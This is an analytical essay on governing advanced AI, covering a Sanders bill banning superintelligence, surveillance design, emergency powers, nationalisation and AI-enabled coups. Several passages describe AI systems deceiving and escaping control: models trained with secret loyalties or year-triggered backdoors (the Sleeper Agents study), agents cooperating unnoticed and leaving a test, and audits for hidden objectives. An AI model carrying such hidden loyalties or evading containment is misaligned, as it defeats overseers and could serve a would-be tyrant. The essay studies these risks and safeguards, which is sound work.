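According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, the sponsors define superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance "across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Three weeks earlier, a summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, had included systems that "match" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, which might have covered models already on sale.

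The bill would also pause work on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The pause would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The department would monitor models throughout development and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting a shutdown command. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

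People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains that a company would be forcibly dissolved and lose its charter.

The definition makes it hard for developers to know whether they risk these penalties. A factory owner knows whether he is enriching uranium, but a developer may not know until after training whether a model outperforms people in most domains, and even then experts will disagree. Unless prosecutors had to prove intent, he could go to prison for training a more capable model than he expected. The 10^25 threshold is much easier to obey, because a company can calculate the number of operations before it starts training.

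The condition for ending the pause is also a weakness. A Congress that disliked AI could keep the department understaffed and prolong the pause for years without voting for it. A president who disliked the pause could appoint friends of the industry, publish a few pages of rules and declare the condition met. President Trump, who would appoint the first secretary if the bill became law during his term, told the United Nations that he would "encourage" superintelligence.

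Blaze Media's *Bern notice* accepts that the dangers deserve attention but objects that a cabinet department deciding which AI systems may proceed would become politicised. It also cites the losses of Amtrak and the Postal Service to question the federal government's competence, while conceding that they prove little about an AI regulator. The worry about politics is stronger, because a secretary who could refuse a charter would have more power over a developer than the Commerce Department showed in June, and the president could dismiss the secretary at any time.

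The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the bill has little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress soon, although several employees of AI companies support it.

Sanders had proposed a cruder control in March. His bill S. 4214 would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. According to LegisLetter's *S. 4214*, the bill covers sites above 20 megawatts that have very dense or liquid-cooled equipment. Enforcing the ban would need no secret inspections, since nobody can hide such a building for long, but it would stop data centres for weather forecasting as well as those for training superintelligence.

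### Surveillance that people can check

Bostrom suggests that technical design could make surveillance safer. Under "structured transparency", several independent parties would have to agree before a system operated, and each official would see only the information they legitimately needed. The scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) discussed Bostrom's hypothesis in a set of notes and asked whether people could build provably beneficial surveillance.

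A small example already exists in biology. Companies make DNA to order, and a customer could in principle order parts of a dangerous virus. SecureDNA, a non-profit organisation, compares orders with a list of hazards while both are encrypted. It doesn't learn what a harmless customer is making, and the customer can't read the list, which would be useful to a terrorist. Such a system prevents a specific harm while revealing very little about anyone.

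Shavit's training checks could work similarly if the inspector's computer reported only whether a run had stayed within the limit. Such checks are realistic for AI training mainly because the forbidden act is so narrow. The freedom tag, by contrast, has to record everything its wearer does because any gesture might matter.

A proof about software can show that a system searches only for the items on its list, but not that the right people control the list. An official who can add a virus to the list can also add a harmless organism that a rival company sells. Independent parties would therefore have to approve each change to the list as well as each search. Similarly, if the mechanisms on MIRI's chips could block work as well as report it, a government that controlled their instructions could block a newspaper's model as easily as a dangerous one.

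### Emergency powers that persist

Governments often keep emergency powers after the emergency ends. Britain introduced identity cards in 1939 for conscription, security and rationing. By 1950, dozens of government bodies were using the records, and police routinely asked motorists for their cards. A driver named Clarence Willcock refused to show his, and in 1951 the Lord Chief Justice criticised using a wartime law for everyday policing. The government abolished the cards in 1952, nearly seven years after the war.

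One of the milder examples is the national emergency over Iran that President Carter declared in November 1979, which presidents were still renewing 45 years later. American law requires both houses of Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, but for decades they almost never did.

Supporters of oversight usually reply that a law can include an expiry date. Such dates have a mixed record. The National Security Agency cited Section 215 of the Patriot Act as its authority to collect phone records in bulk. The section was due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress kept extending it until it lapsed in March 2020. The expiry dates did force legislators to debate the power, and in 2015 they used one of those debates to end the bulk collection. So an expiry date can help, particularly if outsiders have learned by then what officials did with the power.

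An expiry date is harder to arrange for a treaty on chips. If countries knew when the limits would end, each would have a reason to prepare for the race that could follow. MIRI's plan would last until researchers could make superintelligence safely, and a council that wanted to keep its powers might never agree that they could. A better arrangement might let the limits lapse unless governments renewed them every few years, with the evidence published and judged by a separate body of scientists. Countries would still have a reason to prepare for a race, but inspectors could look for the preparations.

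People also could not leave the jurisdiction of a world authority. Someone who dislikes Chinese censorship can, with luck and money, move to another country, and a developer who dislikes the EU AI Act can sell elsewhere. Bostrom calls world government a "single point of failure", since a regime captured by a bad ideology might never permit a rival that showed people something better. He also writes that if one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a country that refused surveillance because it valued privacy would resemble a failed state that shelters pirates. By that reasoning, the more freedom from surveillance a country gave its people, the more reason other countries would have to coerce it.

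The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a country withdraw with three months' notice, and North Korea used this right in 2003 while working toward a bomb. A right to leave is the central difficulty for an AI treaty too, because it protects a country from an abusive council but also lets that country restart the AI race. The difficulty is smaller if the treaty is narrow. If the council controls only very large training runs, a country that cannot leave can still make its own laws on almost everything else.

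### Acting before a disaster

One of Bostrom's arguments for early action is aimed at people who fear the state. He suggests that a careful monitoring project begun in calm times might reduce the risk of totalitarianism by preventing a worse project that a government would rush through during a crisis. Dean Ball relies on a similar prediction when he argues for giving the state a narrow role now.

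The history of genetic engineering supports the idea that early, moderate rules can prevent stricter ones. In 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on precautions for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The National Institutes of Health turned these into guidelines the next year. Congress considered several stricter bills in 1977 but passed none of them, and the institutes relaxed the guidelines as the experiments proved safer than people had feared. But no disaster occurred, so nobody knows whether Congress would still have held back after one.

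American wiretapping provides that harder test. In 1978 Congress created a special court to approve surveillance of foreign agents inside the country. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly let the National Security Agency intercept some international calls without the court's approval, and in 2008 Congress legalised much of what the agency had been doing. The early, narrow law did not prevent wider surveillance, but it gave journalists and judges a standard for saying that the government had broken the law.

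After an AI disaster, the threat to liberty may depend on whether the government already knows where the chips are. A government with a register of chips can shut down a few hundred data centres within a day, legally or not, which is a dangerous power for a frightened cabinet to have. A government without one would have to look for the chips, and it might search homes, offices and universities, demand customer records from every cloud company and detain engineers who seemed to be hiding something. On balance the register looks like the smaller threat to liberty, provided that it records machines and not what people do with them. Its advantage shrinks as training needs less computing power. If efficiency really does triple every year, a government that waited five years would find that the machines worth registering were in people's homes.

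## A state monopoly on advanced AI and the danger of a coup

A government that knew where every advanced chip was could use the chips itself as easily as it could switch them off. Some American writers on national security want the US government to use them in a single federal project to build the most capable AI. State ownership is the strongest instrument of oversight, but it is also dangerous. A licensing agency can stop a company from using a model, but a government that owned the best models could use them against its own citizens.

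### Plans for a single project

The idea reached a wide audience through *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published on 4 June 2024. Its chapter *IV. The Project* predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the American government will run some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does knowledge work at least as well as people. Aschenbrenner compares the likely arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Cloud providers, laboratories and the government would form a joint venture, the laboratories would "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) agree to merge, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

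He calls this a forecast, but he also argues that no other arrangement is sane. Private laboratories could not stop Chinese spies from copying a superintelligent model, because that would take strict vetting, constant monitoring and physical protection that only a state can provide. Competing companies would also rush through the most dangerous period, when they might have to delay a training run for three months on ambiguous evidence. He adds that a chief executive should not command a superintelligence, just as one should not command a nuclear arsenal.

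By autumn 2026 the government had taken one company's models offline, delayed another's launch and set up a task force to deal with the industry. But the laboratories had not merged, and Congress had not appropriated the trillions of dollars that Aschenbrenner expects. His deadline has not passed, but Kannegieter (2024) warned in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the timetable rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that treating AI mainly as a matter of national security is dangerous, and that Aschenbrenner neglects the option of a pause and is too pessimistic about cooperation between countries.

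A commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI in November 2024. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, then worked out what one would need. The brothers run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises on AI and national security, and they interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year. They believe that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. One researcher told them that people joked about his employer being "the leading Chinese AI lab". They also warn that American data centres depend on Chinese components, which could contain hidden means of spying or sabotage. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because the interviews are anonymous and parts of the text are blacked out. But some thefts are public knowledge. For example, a former Google engineer stole AI trade secrets for Chinese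 firms.

The 2026 proposals had more to do with money. Adam Thierer's June paper for the R Street Institute, *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the government to own half of each large AI company. It also reports that Trump administration officials had held preliminary talks with companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, about acquiring shares or sharing profits. Thierer calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation and equity stakes "soft". How much control a stake gives the government depends on its terms. When the government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, it agreed not to have a seat on the board. An owner of half the voting shares could choose much of the board and, through it, the people who decide what a model will do.

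### Why rulers have needed other people

Rulers need soldiers to obey them, officials to carry out their decisions and taxpayers to fund both, and any of these people can refuse. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many soldiers moved slowly, a commander did not carry out an order to drag lawmakers from the building, and within hours 190 lawmakers voted to end martial law. In 1972 the White House gave the American tax commissioner, Johnnie Walters, a list of the president's opponents to investigate, and he locked it in a safe. Charles I of England ruled for eleven years without a parliament, but had to call one in 1640 because he could not pay for a war with the Scots.

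Soldiers' refusal to obey is an unreliable check, since they fired on the crowds in Beijing in 1989. Still, a plot can fail even when nearly everyone goes along with it. Suppose a coup needs 100 officers and each has a 5% chance of warning somebody. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them keep quiet is about 0.6%.

AI that could do officers' work would remove most of the risk a coup plotter takes in relying on them. Copies of one model usually behave the same way, so he would need one system to obey him instead of a hundred people. He might not need taxpayers either. Harris and Harris imagine a dictator who gets his revenue from an automated economy and so has no practical reason even to keep his people alive. Political scientists have long debated a milder version of this problem in countries that depend on oil revenue, where rulers who can do without taxes may have less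 reason to listen to their citizens.

Aschenbrenner reassures people who fear a government project that the American military could already seize the country but does not, thanks to laws, courts and habits such as generals' refusal to follow illegal orders. Yet he also warns that the head of an AI company could stage a coup without the employees' help, because AI would have replaced most of them by then. He does not apply this reasoning to the state, although replacing soldiers with AI would likewise leave the generals who refuse illegal orders with nobody to command.

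### Three ways to a coup

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They consider AI that is more capable than people at most tasks and identify three risk factors.

1. **Open loyalty to one leader.** A president or general replaces human staff with AI systems that obey him personally, and nobody has to be deceived about whom they serve.
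2. **Secret loyalty.** Somebody inside an AI developer trains a model to serve him while it appears to serve its users. If that model helps to train its successors, it can pass the loyalty on to them.
3. **Exclusive access.** A few people alone can use systems that outperform everyone else at hacking, strategy, persuasion or weapons design.

These factors lead to different kinds of coup. A head of state might use a war or unrest to justify automating the army quickly, insist that the machines obey him, and then ignore an election result or a court ruling. A company's chief executive might sell the army robots that pass every test but later obey him. Someone with exclusive access to advanced AI might not need robots at first. He could spend a year using the equivalent of millions of brilliant advisers to discredit his opponents, win over officials and find weaknesses in military networks,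 and act openly only when nobody could stop him.

A national project would increase the first and third risks because it would place the best AI under one chain of command and deny everyone else access to it. It would reduce the chance that a private executive plants a secret loyalty in the AI, but a government scientist could also plant one.

All of this remains speculative, since nobody has staged such a coup and armies still depend on people in nearly every important role. The July attack on Hugging Face offers evidence both for and against the danger. OpenAI took days to notice that its agents were cooperating, so a developer could plausibly overlook a hidden loyalty in its own model. But OpenAI also could not keep its agents inside a test, and a plotter would be taking a great risk by relying on robots that might abandon their orders to pursue some trivial goal. The danger becomes serious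 if engineers learn to control AI reliably before it is settled who may give it orders.

### A lost balance without a coup

A country could also leave the narrow corridor, in which state and society check each other, without anyone breaking the law. Bullock and colleagues describe how this might happen at the level of the individual official, the agency and the democratic process.

Officials lose discretion when AI enforces the law. In 2022 American regulators made Tesla recall software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers often do. Police officers overlook many such infractions, but those a machine commits are all visible, and a machine that watches people could report every infraction they commit. Bullock and colleagues fear that such "perfect enforcement" would make ordinary laws oppressive. They also expect better AI to make some decisions fairer.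 The American tax authority audits many poor families, especially Black single mothers, partly because their returns are simple enough for its crude software to handle. A more capable system could consider a family's circumstances and examine the complicated returns of the rich.

The agency becomes one large system that copies itself whenever it has more work. Whoever sets its instructions controls every decision it makes, without having to persuade regional managers or case workers. The paper lists "fewer principal-agent problems" among the possible benefits, meaning that subordinates would follow their instructions more faithfully. That helps when a welfare office loses claims through carelessness, but a system that removed all such problems would also have removed Walters, who did not follow his instructions faithfully.

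At the democratic level, the writers discuss "digital twins", models of individual citizens that could advise the government or vote on their behalf. They suggest it might be reasonable to let a twin stand in for a citizen if it represented that person's interests accurately in 99% of cases. The danger depends largely on whether the remaining errors favour one side. If 150 million twins each had a 1% chance of voting for the wrong candidate, and the errors all favoured the same side, that side would gain up to 1.5 million votes and its rival would lose as many. Someone would also have to choose the twins' training data, and it would be hard to stop a government that wanted to stay in office from influencing that choice.

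The opposite failure, the absent state, would follow if private groups adopted AGI much faster than governments did. People could use it to invent false identities, hide money in elaborate financial structures and coordinate insurgencies. Billions of agents acting for their owners could also produce more activity than any authority could follow. Refusing to use AI would therefore not be enough to keep governments inside the corridor.

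Bullock and colleagues recommend combining human and automated administration, using technology that protects privacy, and experimenting locally with new institutions. Combining the two kinds of administration will help only if the humans have time to disagree with the automated decisions. An official who must approve 10,000 of them in an eight-hour day has less than three seconds for each, which is too little time for her approval to protect anyone.

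### Thierer's case against government control

Thierer rejects both hard and soft nationalisation because they assume that AI is too important to leave to competition. He sees markets as a way to discover which ideas work. If the government owned the AI companies, officials would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support, and their mistakes would be harder to correct because fewer competitors would be trying something else. He also argues that state control of communications technology has harmed free speech.

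The history of the American telephone system, which Thierer studied earlier in his career, illustrates his fear. The government took over the system in August 1918 as a wartime measure and returned it a year later. During that year, the Postmaster General raised charges and worked closely with the dominant company, AT&T, which came out stronger. This suggests that a state owner may protect the largest firm from its rivals instead of controlling it.

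The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* uses "nationalization" to mean a single federal rulebook, which is much milder than state ownership. One of its arguments applies better to actual state ownership. The economic historian Robert Higgs thought that private investment stayed low in the late 1930s because business owners no longer trusted the government to leave their property alone. Other economists explain the slump differently, but a developer that expected the government to take half its shares next year would think hard before building a $20 billion data centre this year.

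Thierer prefers broad taxes and general regulations. This is a good answer to the Sanders proposal, because a tax on profits can share AI's wealth with the public without giving any official a vote on a model's output. But it doesn't address Aschenbrenner's concerns well, since a tax does not stop a foreign spy or an ambitious chief executive.

### If the state stays out

Without nationalisation, the power of AI would stay with whoever built it. One former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that the job of the company's board is "to pretend to oversee the company", though some current employees disagreed. As AI takes over research, fewer people inside a laboratory need to know what its best model is doing, and Harris and Harris think the number could fall to one.

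Private firms have become rulers before. By the early nineteenth century the English East India Company governed much of India with an army roughly twice the size of Britain's. Its shareholders were not accountable to the Indians whose taxes funded its rule, and competitors did not displace it. The British state took over its territories in 1858, after a huge rebellion, and also ruled them without the Indians' consent. The example is evidence against private power, but it does not show that public ownership makes people free.

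A modern AI company is in a weaker position than the East India Company was. It has no army, other companies sell similar products, and prosecutors can enter its offices. These protections depend on a state that understands the technology and on rivals that stay close behind. If one developer pulled far ahead of both its rivals and the government, the market competition Thierer relies on would no longer restrain it, and a court order might arrive too late. The state can deal with much of this danger without owning the models if its courts, auditors and prosecutors have enough technical staff.

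### One project or several

Davidson and Hadshar compared a single merged project with separate projects in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They concluded that merging was probably a mistake. They could not tell whether it would reduce racing or improve security, but they were fairly sure it would concentrate power.

Whether having several AI projects reduces the risk of a coup depends on how much of the armed forces a plotter needs to control. Suppose the forces buy equal shares of their AI from each supplier, and a plotter has a 2% chance of planting a hidden loyalty in each supplier's model, independently of the others.

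| Number of suppliers | Chance that he corrupts at least one | Chance that he controls more than half the systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 0.12% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 0.008% |

Several AI suppliers are far safer than one if a coup plotter needs most of the forces. But many successful plotters have needed only a small unit near the capital, and in that case each extra supplier gives the plotter another opportunity. Systems from the other suppliers could still resist him, which would be impossible with a single supplier. The figures also assume that suppliers fail independently, which is false if they train on one another's output. Even independent suppliers offer no protection against a president who can order all of them to build systems that obey him.

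A merger would end the race among American companies, and the combined project could use some of its lead to work on safety, but the race with China might get worse. Everyone Harris and Harris consulted on the question agreed that the project would use too much energy to hide. Harris and Harris expect China to respond by accelerating its own work and sabotaging the American effort, though they add that China might do this anyway. Companies can also agree to pause together without merging, but each would need a way to check that the others had kept to the agreement.

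Guards can protect one site more easily than five, but a thief who got into the one site would find everything. The original Manhattan Project had army security and a remote desert laboratory, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs still passed its main secrets to the Soviet Union. Secrecy also hid the project from the people who were supposed to supervise it. Aschenbrenner notes that Congress and even the vice president did not know about it, and he wants the Senate to confirm the new project's senior officials.

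A monopoly would harm pluralist freedom most, because a single project would decide for everyone what models refuse, and users would have no rival to switch to. Aschenbrenner expects a private and varied market in civilian AI to return "once the initial peril has passed", much as Boeing used its bomber technology for airliners. But the people running the project would decide when the peril had passed, and governments have often been slow to give up emergency powers.

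The security case supports federal help with vetting, counterintelligence and protecting data centres, and perhaps legal minimum standards for all three. It does not show that one organisation has to own the models.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If human refusal to follow orders has protected people from their rulers, engineers could try to design the machines that replace humans to refuse some orders too. Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose this in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They warn of "AI henchmen", agents that would break any law for the person in charge, and argue that governments should not use AI agents in powerful roles unless the agents are designed to obey the law.

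A military drone should refuse an order to surround a legislature to prevent a vote, whoever gives it, but the legality of many other orders is harder to judge. Even federal judges disagreed about the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, and a military AI could not have determined in advance which of them to follow. If it refused every doubtful order, it would hamper legitimate operations, and its developer's view of the law would in effect overrule an elected government's. If it always accepted the government's own legal opinion, a president could get it to follow unlawful orders by appointing a compliant lawyer.

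American military law offers a reasonable middle course. Soldiers may presume that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. An AI system could apply the same standard and send doubtful orders to a human officer, with a record that a court or congressional committee could later read. This would not stop a ruler who changed the law first, as dictators have often done through obedient parliaments. It would also protect nobody if the government kept an unrestricted version of the model, so the rule has to cover every copy.

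Harris and Harris point out that nuclear command is an imperfect model for these controls, because the operator of a nuclear weapon chooses little more than where to aim and whether to launch, while the user of a general model can ask for anything. A project would therefore need some way to check requests as well as the people who make them. Harris and Harris suggest requiring several independent people to approve major decisions and forbidding anyone to consult a highly persuasive model alone.

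### Consent, access and audits

A legislature could require its own consent before the government replaces people with AI in roles that involve force, such as soldiers, police officers and prison guards. The American Constitution, whose drafters feared standing armies, bars Congress from funding an army for more than two years at a time. A similar rule for automated forces would make the president ask Congress regularly for permission. Congress would have to write the rule before the machines were deployed, because if it voted to withdraw consent afterwards, it would depend on their commander to obey. A majority loyal to the president might approve whatever he wanted, but he would still have to ask in public, which would give opponents time to organise.

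Courts and opposition parties also need to understand what the executive is doing. If only the president's staff had the best AI, they could write a 5,000-page budget or a legal theory overnight, and nobody else could examine it before the vote. Congress had a milder version of this problem in the early 1970s, when it relied heavily on the White House for budget figures. In 1974 it created the Congressional Budget Office to produce its own. By the same reasoning, the legislature, the courts and the main opposition party could have access to models as capable as the executive's, on servers whose logs the executive cannot read.

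This remedy weakens security, because every new group of users gives spies another way in. An opposition politician could also misuse a model that writes malicious software. The law could allow wide access to AI for general research and analysis while limiting the most dangerous abilities to a few supervised teams. It should not let the president decide which abilities to restrict.

Audits for hidden loyalties address the danger of a model that appears to obey the law until a certain moment, which none of these rules can prevent. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when a prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. The researchers had planted it to test whether it would survive, but someone plotting a coup could use the same method.

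A later experiment was more encouraging. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could inspect the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model as an ordinary customer would, failed. Someone plotting a coup would try harder to hide a model's loyalty than the researchers did to hide the goal, and might tamper with the data or with the AI tools that auditors use. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want audits to cover a developer's staff and computer systems as well as its finished models.

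Auditors need the deepest access where the government is least willing to give it. A private company can let several competing audit firms examine its model under a confidentiality agreement, but a classified national project would choose its own inspectors from people with security clearances. The officials who grant those clearances can usually revoke them.
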